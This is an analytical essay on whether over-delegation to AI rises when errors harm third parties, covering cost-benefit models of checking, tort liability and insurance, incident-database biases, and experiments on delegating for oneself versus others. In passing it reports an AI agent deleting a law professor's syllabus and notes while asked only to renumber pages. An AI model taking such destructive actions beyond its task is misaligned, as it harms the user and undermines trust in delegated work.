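# Who bears the cost of AI errors as a predictor of over-delegation

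## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Over-delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means handing a task to an AI system with less checking than the likely harm from its errors justifies. Sometimes the cause is overconfidence in the system. Another explanation is that people delegate too much when an error would hurt somebody else, or when they have little at stake themselves. If that is right, over-delegation should be common where a mistake would harm a pedestrian, a customer or an opposing party in court, and rarer where the person delegating stands to lose a lot.

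An AI error can harm the person who delegated the task, other people, or both. Suppose a driver switches on a system that steers and brakes, looks down at a phone, and the car hits a cyclist. The cyclist suffers most, though the driver was in danger too. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and files them unread, and some of the cases do not exist, the client, the other side and the court all bear the consequences, and the lawyer may face a penalty. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) attributes such filings to two failures: the system produced false information, and the user did not verify it. In other cases, the loss falls on the person who delegated the task. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that William Baude of the University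 of Chicago had Anthropic's Claude renumber some pages and lost a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

### When delegation becomes over-delegation

The delegator is the person or organisation that hands a task or decision to an AI system. A third party is someone who did not choose the delegation but can be harmed by the AI's errors. Delegation here can involve any amount of checking, from reading every line of a draft to leaving an agent to run overnight. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions by itself, such as editing files or sending messages. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses "delegation" more narrowly, for cases where someone adopts an AI output into a consequential decision with limited verification, limited comparison with alternatives or reduced deliberation.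 Asking a chatbot for background information does not count under that definition. The narrower meaning covers the behaviour people worry about, but it doesn't settle whether the limited checking was a mistake.

Deciding whether someone is over-delegating requires a benchmark. Suppose an AI system gets 2% of some task wrong, each error costs everyone affected a total of $10,000, and a check that takes $20 of somebody's time catches three in four errors. Without the check, the expected loss is $200 per task. The check removes $150 of that, so skipping it is over-delegation. If each error cost $500 instead, the same check would save only $7.50, less than it costs, and accepting every output unread would be sensible. In general, skipping the check is over-delegation when *pqL* > *c*, where *p* is the error rate, *q* is the share of errors caught, *L* is the total loss per error and *c* is the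 cost of checking. *L* includes everyone's losses, even those the delegator doesn't bear.

A high rate of delegation is weak evidence of over-delegation. People who delegate nine tasks in ten to a system that rarely errs may still be checking its work enough, and someone who delegates only one in ten may have chosen a task they should have done themselves. The amount of checking needed also falls as systems improve, so a level that was reckless with one model may be ample with its successor.

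Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, provided a borderline case in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*, he had resolved not to give the company's coding agent, Codex, full access to his computer, but gave in after two hours because the agent seemed to behave reasonably. He worried that failures are "maybe catastrophic" but so rare that people will stop guarding against them. Multiplying a tiny *p* by a huge *L* can put a case on either side of the line between reasonable delegation and over-delegation, and we can't tell which side this one falls on just because Altman delegated.

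Delegators also have to rely on a perceived error rate, meaning how often they believe the AI fails. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a sepsis-prediction tool from the company Epic that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer during testing. A hospital that used the validation figures to decide how much to check would have checked too little, even if it cared about its patients. So evidence that people over-delegate when a stranger bears the harm doesn't by itself show that they do so *because* a stranger bears it. A good test would give participants the true error rate, or at least measure what they believe it to be.

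### Who says that high stakes hold people back

The willingness brake is the idea that people's reluctance to hand over risky tasks will limit AI autonomy even where the AI is capable. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for this idea, expect people to be constantly tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but they write that the resulting risks will be "a natural check against ceding too much control". They argue, largely on commercial grounds, that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They point out that the cautious Waymo leads on safety in self-driving cars, while Cruise had trouble with its licence and was heading for closure, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

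They attribute slow adoption in high-consequence work to regulation as well as reluctance, so a hospital that keeps AI out of diagnosis because a regulator requires it to is not evidence of reluctance. They also concede that races to the bottom on safety, in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking, happened because companies could push the harm from poor safety onto other people. So even by their account, reluctance depends on the decision-maker bearing the loss.

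Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, say more flatly that people tend not to delegate very high-stakes tasks. They cite Lubars and Tan (2019), *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, but that survey is weak support for the claim. Lubars and Tan collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks and found no statistically significant correlation between perceived risk and willingness to delegate after correcting for the number of tests. Respondents were reluctant to delegate nearly all the tasks, and on average they did not prefer full automation for any of them.

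Newer work gives more support to the idea that the prospect of costly errors restrains delegation. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave an agent wide latitude on low-stakes work but wanted to confirm irreversible actions, and many of the 289 US adults in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) wanted humans to keep oversight or final authority. But stated preferences are limited evidence of what people will do. Altman's rule lasted two hours, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno observe that most studies of reliance on AI measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use.

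### Three claims that can come apart

The explanation combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The third-party claim is that people over-delegate more when the AI's errors harm others. The low-stakes claim is that people over-delegate more when they have little to lose. The willingness brake is the claim that people hold back from delegating when they have a lot to lose.

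| | The loss is small | The loss is large |
|---|---|---|
| **The delegator bears it** | An agent misfiles some of its user's photos. The low-stakes claim predicts over-delegation. | An agent empties its user's savings account. The willingness brake predicts restraint. |
| **Someone else bears it** | A shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong delivery date. The third-party and low-stakes claims both predict over-delegation. | A clinic's system misses a patient's cancer. The same two claims predict over-delegation, unless penalties or conscience bring the loss back to the delegator. |

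The claim that bearing the loss restrains over-delegation is the simplest to test, at least in principle. A study could increase the loss the delegator bears and measure whether checking rises enough to match. The low-stakes claim is harder to test because a small loss justifies little checking. Finding that people barely glance at how an agent has sorted their photos is therefore not evidence of over-delegation. Evidence would have to show that they check less than even the small loss warrants, which is most plausible where small losses repeat thousands of times.

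In the bottom row, the third-party and low-stakes claims are confounded, because a delegator whose errors harm only a stranger has little at stake personally. One way to separate them is to hold the delegator's own loss fixed and add a loss to a stranger. This raises the total at risk and therefore the amount of checking that is justified. A delegator who was checking just enough before and changes nothing is now over-delegating, and low personal stakes cannot be the reason, because they have not changed.

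Driver assistance is an awkward test case for the opposite reason. A crash endangers both the driver and the people outside the car. If drivers stop watching the road anyway, that counts against the willingness brake, but it does not show that they would have watched more closely if the risk had been theirs alone.

The clearest evidence would come from an experiment that gives everyone the same task and the same AI with a disclosed error rate, randomly varies who bears the loss from an error and how large that loss is, and records how much people check the AI's work. Outside the laboratory, these factors rarely vary one at a time. For example, lawyers filing briefs and professors tidying folders differ in who bears the loss, but also in their deadlines, training, software and workplace rules.

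### Delegator, client and stranger

"Someone else" in the table covers two groups. An invented citation can harm both a lawyer's client and the opposing party, but the client chose the lawyer, may share in the savings from using AI, and can complain or leave, while the opposing party had no choice and can at most ask the court for a remedy. We should therefore distinguish three roles: the delegator, the person the delegator acts for (a client, a patient, an employer), and the stranger harmed by an error. A client who never agreed to the use of AI is also a third party, but has more influence over the delegator than a stranger does. Someone who takes good care of a client's money may still take very little care to avoid harming a pedestrian, so a finding about how delegators treat clients is weak evidence about how they treat strangers, and vice versa.

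Studies often merge these roles. Lubars and Tan measured the impact of failure by asking whether it would badly affect "my life or the lives of others". A respondent who agreed might have had either in mind, so the answers can't be used to separate the willingness brake from the third-party claim. However, their survey had two versions. One asked people how much AI they would want when doing a task themselves, and the other asked how much they would want when asking someone else to do it, which puts the respondent in the client's position. Risk had a slight negative correlation with delegation in the client version (between −0.11 and −0.14, not significant after correction) and no detectable correlation in the other. This is weak evidence at most, but it is in the direction one would expect if people want others to be more cautious on their behalf than they are themselves.

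Li and colleagues use finer categories, separating users who act in their own interests, users who act for an organisation, and people who never used the system. Even so, the lawyer's client and the lawyer's opponent would normally both count as outside individuals. The legal terms can be confusing too, because Gabison and Xian treat the delegator as the principal and the AI as the agent, but a lawyer is also the client's agent. Their analysis shows one way a stranger's loss can return to the delegator. Under US law, people who carelessly select or supervise an agent can be liable for the harm it does to others. Such liability raises the delegator's cost share, the fraction of the loss that falls on the delegator once expected penalties are counted.

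### Why incident records mislead

Public databases of AI incidents are the easiest evidence to find on who gets hurt, but they are easy to misread. Li and colleagues examined 499 generative AI incidents and found that most harmed people who had not used the system. This is weak support for the third-party claim because 198 of the incidents involved malicious use, such as deepfake fraud, where the aim was often to hurt someone. The 23 cases they classed as "improper use" are the closest to over-delegation. In these, someone failed to review AI output on a task that requires a licence or has to meet professional standards. Li and colleagues also discuss an earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents by Velázquez and colleagues, which found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. They attribute the difference to generative AI harming different people than older kinds of AI do. They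 may be right, but the result depends so much on which incidents are included that it is poor evidence of how carefully people delegate.

Many incidents also never reach a database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters an incident must pass. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to survive, and the record has to reach a person who reports it. The database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Biases at these stages multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injury to a stranger has an 80% chance of passing each filter and a private loss has a 50% chance. About 26% of the injuries and under 2% of the private losses would pass all six, so if the two were equally common, the database would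 contain roughly 17 injuries for every private loss.

The gap need not be that wide, but there are good reasons to expect one. An injured stranger has a motive to complain, and lawsuits and police reports create records that journalists can find. Someone whose agent wrecks a folder usually restores a backup and carries on. Baude's loss became news because Baude chose to publicise it as a warning. Li and colleagues note that employees who use AI against their employer's rules have a reason to keep quiet.

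Survey data on road crashes provide a parallel. The *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015), commissioned by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, covered 2,299 crashes and found that about three in ten were not reported to the police. Among crashes that damaged only property, 39.0% of the unreported ones involved a single vehicle, against 14.7% of the reported ones. Combined with the overall reporting rate for such crashes, those shares imply that police heard about some 40% of the single-vehicle crashes and some 70% of those involving another vehicle. The size of the damage, rather than who suffered it, probably explains part of this gap. The median repair bill was $723 in the unreported damage-only crashes and $1,784 in the reported ones, and the main reason people gave for not reporting was that the harm was not serious enough.

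AI incident databases have further biases. Their entries favour acute, legally visible and socially alarming events, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), and large English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that contributors to the AI Incident Database, one of the main collections, submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media cover. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists Tesla as the most frequent deployer in that database, with 39 incidents, or 6%. A famous carmaker whose crashes attract reporters would rank high there even if its drivers were no more careless than others.

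The bias does not always exaggerate harm to third parties. Mengesha and colleagues' examples of incidents likely to go missing include a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Third parties bear that loss, but it is spread so thinly that no one has the resources to pursue it.

Even a complete list of incidents would lack a denominator. A raw count depends on how readily people report, how much they use the system and how often use leads to harm, and Mengesha and colleagues note that usage figures are missing or private for most types of AI harm. Comparing lawyers with people who let agents edit their own files would require the number of AI-assisted filings and the number of agent-edited folders. It would also require knowing how much each group checked, since careless people often avoid harm and careful people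 sometimes suffer it.

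## Why the placement of the loss should matter: the economic argument

Suppose that checking an AI's work costs *c* and catches every error. The AI errs with probability *p*, and an error costs everyone affected a total of *L*, of which the delegator bears a share *s*. The delegator doesn't know *p* and has to go by a belief about it, *q*. (Earlier, *q* stood for the share of errors that a check catches. Here that share is 100%, so the letter is free.)

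A delegator who cares only about their own costs skips the check when *c* > *qsL*. The check is worth making for everyone taken together when *c* < *pL*. Over-delegation therefore happens when *qsL* < *c* < *pL*.

Take a $600 check on an AI that errs one time in ten, where each error costs $20,000. Unchecked work loses $2,000 per task on average, so skipping the check wastes $1,400. Whether the delegator skips it anyway depends on *s* and *q*:

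| Delegator's share of the loss | Error rate the delegator believes | Loss the delegator expects to bear | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | $400 | Skip the check |
| 100% | 10% | $2,000 | Check |
| 100% | 2% | $400 | Skip the check |

Two of these delegators skip the check for different reasons. One knows the AI's error rate but bears only a fifth of the loss, while the other bears the whole loss but underestimates the error rate by a factor of five. An observer who sees only the skipped check can't tell them apart, because the decision depends on *q* multiplied by *s*. Publishing the true error rate would make the mistaken delegator check, but it would change nothing for the well-informed one, for whom checking is worthwhile only if they bear at least 30% of the loss. When someone who already bears the whole loss skips a worthwhile check, only underestimation can explain it.

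The model gives less support to the low-stakes claim. If the delegator bears the whole loss (*s* = 1) and estimates the risk correctly (*q* = *p*), their comparison is the same as the one for everyone combined, however small *L* is. A small personal stake leads to over-delegation only when somebody else bears the rest of the loss or when the delegator underestimates the risk.

The argument that higher stakes make people less willing to delegate holds up better. The mistaken delegator in the table would start checking once the loss passed $30,000, even if their beliefs stayed the same. Checking may also get more expensive as the stakes rise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that rigorous monitoring of high-consequence tasks can make a human the cheaper choice, which would limit delegation even among people who aren't reluctant to delegate.

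In practice, most checking is partial. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats it as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to clean up if it gets through. A worker who counts all ten hours should check until about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. If the worker counts only two of those hours, because other people would spend the other eight, the same calculation gives about 4.5%. Underestimating the error rate by a factor of a little over five would do the same damage.

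Lijo's model also implies that a more accurate AI mostly saves checking time. Until the AI is good enough to need no checking, a sensible worker reduces checking only to the point where the same share of errors gets through, much as risk compensation among drivers can cancel the benefit of a safer car.

### Externality and moral hazard

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on someone who had no part in it. A pedestrian, for example, has no contract with the driver and can't ask for a discount to make up for the driver's inattention. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the idea to firms that run AI agents. Each firm decides how much to spend on verification by weighing the expense against the liability it actually faces. The paper calls this liability the "priced liability wedge", and it works much like *s*. Spending on verification rises with the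 wedge and with the number of agents, and falls as the agents become more reliable at doing what people want. If the wedge is zero, the firm spends the minimum however many agents it runs. These results depend on the assumption that firms maximise profit, so they are predictions to test rather than evidence that firms behave this way.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, reach a similar result for agents that operate inside a user's online accounts. The company providing the agent bears only part of the harm to the platform, its other users and the people they deal with, so it invests too little in safety. But if a platform can ban agents at will, users and developers invest too little in useful automation. Zhang and Xu would protect access only for agents that meet verifiable requirements, such as leaving records that others can audit.

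Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else covers the loss and can't see how careful you are. Insurance is the standard example, but it also occurs in employment. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker whose rewards and penalties differ from the employer's gains and losses. In their main numerical example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. Handing a task to the AI without checking the result reduces the worker's expected rewards, net of penalties, by 1.4 units and the employer's expected gains, net of losses, by 2.6. The worker therefore benefits whenever doing the task by hand would take more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer values the saved effort at 30% of its worth to the worker, or at most 1.5 units in this example, and so always loses.

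These workers know how good the AI is. When Huang and colleagues instead let them believe that it succeeds 70% of the time, more of them over-delegate. So bad incentives and bad estimates can each cause over-delegation alone, and together they can cause more of it.

An employer or client can protect themselves in ways that a stranger can't. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, notes that customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a riskier one, which gives the seller a reason to take care even without a lawsuit. A client could likewise demand a lower fee from a lawyer who files AI drafts without reading them, but clients often don't know when a lawyer does this.

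### How liability raises the delegator's share, and where it fails

Courts can shift the loss back to the delegator. Under strict liability, the delegator pays for any harm they cause. Under the negligence rule, which is much more common, they pay only if they took less care than the court's standard requires. Under either rule, the delegator who bears 20% of the $20,000 loss would make the $600 check if a court reliably made them pay the victim's $16,000 after an unchecked error. Without the check, they would expect to lose $2,000 per task.

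Under the negligence rule, however, someone who checks properly owes nothing for the errors that a proper check misses, so they have too little reason to limit how many tasks they hand over. This matters for AI agents because they can repeat a task thousands of times at little cost.

Both rules depend on the victim discovering the harm, tracing it and suing. If only one victim in twenty recovers the $16,000, the delegator's share of the loss rises from 20% to 24%. The expected private loss is then $480, and the check still isn't worth making for the delegator. It would be worth making only if more than one victim in eight recovered. Shavell's remedy is to increase damages to make up for the injurers who escape liability. Here, damages would be multiplied by twenty, to $320,000.

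But many people don't have $320,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. A delegator with $30,000 who faces those scaled-up damages one time in twenty expects to lose $530 per task, including their own part of the loss, so they skip the check. A penalty designed to make up for rare detection can therefore fail because the delegator can't pay it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize earlier writers for using the same terms for injurers who escape and injurers who are insolvent. The distinction matters here because higher damages help only with the first group.

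Negligence gives people with few assets somewhat more reason to take care than strict liability does, because taking proper care frees them from liability. Suppose a stranger bears the entire $20,000 loss, the court always catches the delegator, and the $600 check finds three in four errors. Under strict liability, the check is worthwhile only for delegators with more than $8,000 in assets, because they still pay for the errors it misses. Under negligence, the cut-off is $6,000, and below that neither rule affects whether they check.

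*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case of the problem. Many providers are young companies with little money, but they can serve thousands of users, and a systematic error could harm many of those users at once. The providers also limit their liability in their terms of service.

People with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, seven tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the injurer would never have had to bear. Legislators can make insurance compulsory, and Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. An insurer can verify that a company has installed a safety device more easily than it can verify how people behave. It is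 hard to verify that someone has read an AI's output, because a log may show that they clicked "approve" but not that they read anything first. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a narrow, deep and restrictive insurance mandate for the most advanced AI over a broad and permissive one.

### Who should answer for an AI agent

An AI agent can't pay damages, so the law has to decide which of the people and companies behind it should pay. The usual starting point is agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, under which a principal is liable for an agent's wrongs if the principal authorised or later ratified them, and also for carelessly selecting or supervising the agent. A comparable rule for AI would raise *s* for people who don't check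 the AI's work.

Kolt sees two difficulties. The Restatement limits liability to foreseeable harm, and AI agents behave unpredictably enough that a careless delegator might often escape liability. Kolt also quotes Oliver's warning that if liability depends on control, operators could avoid it by not controlling their AI at all. The delegator's share of the loss would then fall as they checked less, which is the opposite of what should happen under the model. Kolt suggests looking instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

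According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Anat Lior goes further and argues for strict liability, by analogy with an employer's liability for employees. Lior accepts that an AI agent may have several principals, such as a developer and a deployer, who are liable together. Strict liability would remove the incentive to avoid looking for errors, but it would not settle how to divide the loss, and the division affects how much care each party takes. If four parties each owed a quarter of the $20,000 and any of them could make the $600 check, each would expect to lose $500 without it. That is less than the check costs, so none would make it unless they agreed by contract who should.

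Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full sum from any party at fault. This doesn't change those averages while all four can pay, but if three are insolvent, the fourth must pay the full sum and so has good reason to check. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends joint and several liability for people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, partly because mock jurors who blamed the AI itself often moved that blame to the victim once they learned that the AI could not be at fault. Colorado's 2026 law instead divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases, according to how much each was to blame.

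Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the basic case for making principals answer to third parties: if principals could keep the gains from their agents' dealings and disown the harms, nobody could safely deal with an agent. They add that human agents face penalties of their own, whereas software doesn't. A person who delegates to a careless employee can count on that employee having something to lose, but with AI, any deterrence has to work through the people who build or use it.

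In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, rather than asking courts simply to treat software as a human agent. They would prevent many of these harms through engineering, such as software interfaces that restrict what an agent can do. This addresses *p* and *L* but not *s*. It looks most promising for online shopping, where banks can already reverse a mistaken purchase, and less so for errors that are harder to reverse, such as a missed cancer.

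### How a clean record lowers the perceived risk

So far *q* has been fixed, but people revise their beliefs as they use a system. Suppose a delegator starts as if they had seen the AI fail once in ten tasks. After *n* more tasks without an error, their estimate is one failure in 10 + *n*. A delegator who bears the whole $20,000 loss should stop making the $600 check once they believe the error rate is below 3%, which takes 24 tasks in a row without an error. A single error on the next task would raise the estimate to 5.7%, and they would start checking again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* likewise describes trust in automation as fragile and quick to collapse after an unexpected error.

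If the true error rate is still 10%, the probability of 24 clean tasks in a row is about 8%. Rarer errors are more dangerous because long clean runs are more likely. An AI that fails once in 200 tasks has a 61% chance of completing 100 without a mistake. Someone who then rounds the risk down to zero will stop checking, however much they stand to lose. According to *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability*, a textbook chapter, people who misjudge the probability of an accident may take too little precaution, but they can also err the other way, since people tend to overestimate vivid and widely reported dangers. News stories about AI disasters might therefore keep some delegators more careful than their own experience would.

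Lijo uses a standard statistical bound to work out how long a clean record should be before someone stops checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold, the number of clean checks must be roughly three divided by that threshold. That means 99 tasks for the 3% threshold, about four times as many as it took to persuade the delegator above, and 352 for Lijo's threshold of 0.85%. The tasks must also be of the same kind, and somebody must have checked them.

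The placement of the loss also affects that last condition. A delegator who doesn't check learns about errors only when they cause trouble that the delegator notices. If the AI fails one time in ten and the delegator hears about only one failure in ten, they have a 79% chance of hearing about no failures in 24 tasks. A delegator who takes silence for success will then conclude that the AI is reliable. Errors that hurt the delegator are hard to miss, but a stranger who is hurt may never find out what went wrong or whom to tell. Pushing the loss onto strangers can therefore lower both *s* and *q*, even though they are separate causes of over-delegation.

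I know of no direct test of this on people in the workplace. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked another AI's financial briefs.

A false belief about the error rate can matter a lot. Being told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did led the reviewer to check seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and to let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

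### Concern for others and fear of blame

The delegators in this model are selfish, but most people aren't entirely selfish. They may dislike hurting a stranger even when they lose nothing themselves, and they may fear an angry client, a disciplinary hearing or a bad conscience. These motives can make people more careful with other people's losses than with their own.

Suppose a delegator gives a stranger's loss half the weight of their own, so a $20,000 loss to the stranger matters to them as much as losing $10,000 themselves. Suppose they also face a one-in-four chance of having to compensate the stranger in full, which adds an expected $5,000, and would pay another $10,000 to avoid the blame. They now treat the stranger's $20,000 loss as if it were $25,000. If the AI errs 2.5% of the time, checking its work is worth $625 to the delegator when the stranger would bear the loss and $500 when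 the delegator would. If the check costs $600, they will make it only for the stranger. They are right to skip it for themselves but too careful with the stranger, because in both cases the check prevents an expected loss of only $500.

Shavell explains in a 2008 survey of the economics of liability that courts sometimes find careful people negligent by mistake, and that under some assumptions people respond by taking excessive care. Similarly, a doctor who fears being blamed for trusting an AI might keep double-checking it long after the checks stop being worthwhile.

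Fear of blame and concern for others both have limits. Blame, like liability, requires someone to notice the harm and trace it to the delegator, although it can still hurt a delegator who has no money. Delegators may also expect to share the blame with the machine. Concern is probably stronger for a client they meet in person than for one of a thousand people who each lose a little. If the same delegator gave the stranger's loss a weight of only one fifth and expected no blame, they would treat the $20,000 loss as $9,000. With an AI that errs 5% of the time, they would make the $600 check when the loss would be their own and skip it when the loss would be the stranger's.

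## Experiments that compare deciding for oneself with deciding for others

Concern for other people and fear of blame can make someone more or less likely to delegate. Someone deciding for another person might make the decision themselves to get it right, or delegate it to avoid being blamed for a mistake. Several experiments test which happens by varying whose outcome is at stake.

The largest difference comes from experiments that didn't involve AI. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham found in 2016 that people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for someone else. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes one experiment in which participants imagined that they or their boss needed a hotel room for a business trip. They could pick the hotel themselves or leave it to an office manager.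 They were more likely to leave it to the manager when the room was for the boss, especially if the options were two-star hotels rather than five-star ones.

Another version tested whether fear of blame explained this. Some participants booked for themselves, some for a boss who would know who had chosen, and some for a boss who would never find out. Participants booking for a boss delegated more if the boss would know, but even those whose boss would never find out delegated more than people booking for themselves. So fear of blame explains only part of the effect, and Steffel and colleagues attribute the rest to a wish not to feel responsible. They reject the idea that participants didn't care about the other person. According to the World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016), people felt worse about decisions that would turn out badly for others.

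All the delegates in these experiments were human, and participants delegated only to people with the authority to take responsibility for the choice. They avoided delegating when they would still be officially responsible for the result, and they avoided delegating to lower-ranking co-workers regardless of who was officially responsible. Choosing for others did not make them more inclined to flip a coin or postpone the decision, neither of which removes responsibility.

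A chatbot is more like the junior co-worker, or even the coin, than the office manager. It follows instructions, nobody can fine or sack it, and the person who used it usually still has to answer for the outcome. If people see AI that way, the hotel experiments give no reason to expect them to delegate more to it when someone else bears the loss, and they might even delegate less. But some people blame machines, as the mock jurors did earlier, and for them an AI system might work as well as an office manager for shifting blame.

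*Delegating Decisions*, by Steffel and Williams, reports eight more experiments on difficult choices that people might regret. People delegated these choices regardless of how important they were or how much expertise the other person had. If these findings carry over to AI, they weaken the case for the willingness brake, because importance didn't hold people back and a delegator who ignores the delegate's expertise can easily delegate too much.

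### Medical AI and patients who feel unique

The best-known comparison involving AI comes from *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), which found that people were less willing to use an AI healthcare provider than a comparable human one. Participants would also pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way round.

Their explanation, "uniqueness neglect", is that people think of their own case as special and expect a machine to treat them like everybody else. Several of the studies support this. Resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unusual, and it disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

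Study 8 varied who the patient was. Participants resisted AI care for themselves but not for an average person. The abstract describes the second case as care for "consumers other than the self", which is too broad, because participants also resisted AI care for another person if that person was unique. Resistance depended on how typical the patient seemed, and people usually think of a typical patient as someone other than themselves.

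This supports the third-party claim less than it first appears to. Participants in study 8 were told that the human and the AI were equally accurate. If they had fully believed this, they would have had no medical reason to prefer either provider for anyone. Uniqueness neglect implies that they accepted the figure for the average patient but expected the AI to do worse on themselves. In the earlier model, this is a higher perceived error rate for themselves, not a lower weight on a stranger's loss.

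Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 2% of patients, each error costs $20,000, and a $600 second opinion catches every error. Someone who accepts that rate for other people but thinks their own risk is 4% expects to lose $800 without a second opinion, so they buy one for themselves. They expect an average patient to lose only $400, so they don't buy one for that patient. They treat the two patients differently because they are too cautious about themselves. If the true rate were 4% for everyone, the same choices would mean over-delegating the other patient's diagnosis. Study 8 doesn't show which of these happens in hospitals, because that depends on how well real systems work for ordinary patients. Either way, the difference comes from beliefs, so better evidence about how the AI performs on different patients would reduce it more than liability would.

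Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, objected to the original paper's statement that participants resisted medical AI even when it performed better. They reanalysed three of the studies, which covered skin-cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants had rated their preference between two providers on a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning indifference. When the AI had a better record than the human, average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97 in the AI's favour. Participants preferred the human only when the two were equally good.

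Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that people see a provider being an AI as a drawback, which they weigh against accuracy and price. They had never claimed that people always reject AI. In one study, participants chose among providers that differed in type (human or AI), accuracy and price. Provider type affected their choices most, accuracy almost as much, and price far less. Longoni and colleagues also pointed out that a better record swayed participants less when the better provider was an AI than when it was a human.

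Both sides accept that a sufficiently better AI can overcome the resistance. In a further reply, *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) complained that other researchers had missed this. They knew of more than 25 articles that cited the original paper. None mentioned the caveat, and a few cited the paper for the opposite conclusion.

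If people's reluctance to use AI works like a fixed penalty, it will discourage them from delegating while AI and humans perform about equally well, but a large enough improvement in the AI will outweigh it. This could happen even when people are deciding about their own cancer care. Delegating would then often be good for patients, but we shouldn't count on reluctance alone to keep humans involved in high-stakes decisions.

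Later reviews are mostly consistent with the uniqueness account. The National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* describes a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personalisation. They tend to avoid it if either condition fails.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a different meta-analysis. People generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but this preference was weaker when the matter had little personal relevance. They showed no significant preference when they judged the quality of the advice as bystanders. This fits the idea that people are more relaxed about AI when they aren't affected. However, a decision may have little personal relevance because it is trivial or far in the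 future, rather than because someone else will suffer if it goes wrong.

A similar gap appears with cars. Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 580 Americans and repeated the study with another 193 people. Respondents preferred lower levels of vehicle automation for themselves than for others. They may not have cared much about other people's safety, but there are other possible explanations. People who consider themselves better drivers than average will expect automation to help them less. Respondents may also want other people's cars to brake automatically because they share the road with those cars.

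### Managers, physicians and the people they decide about

*Only a Coward hides behind AI?*, by Freisinger and Schneider, found the opposite for layoffs. The study used two experiments and interviews to examine how people feel about handing a layoff decision to AI. Decision-makers were less willing to hand it over when deciding on other people's behalf than when they weren't. The people affected by the decision didn't generally prefer a human decision-maker. The journal version appeared in 2024 as *Decoding decision delegation to artificial intelligence*.

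The hotel experiments suggest one reason for this difference. If an AI can't take responsibility for a layoff, handing it the decision doesn't relieve the manager of responsibility and may look cowardly. The manager may then insist on deciding personally, out of respect for the employee or to protect their own reputation, so their reluctance to delegate isn't a sign that the employee wants a human to decide.

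Layoffs are also an odd test of how people respond to the risk of AI errors, because the employee loses a job even if the AI makes the decision the employer wanted. A manager who trusted the system completely might still think it wrong to let software dismiss someone. The experiments are therefore better evidence about who people think should make painful decisions than about how carefully they would check an AI system that might make mistakes.

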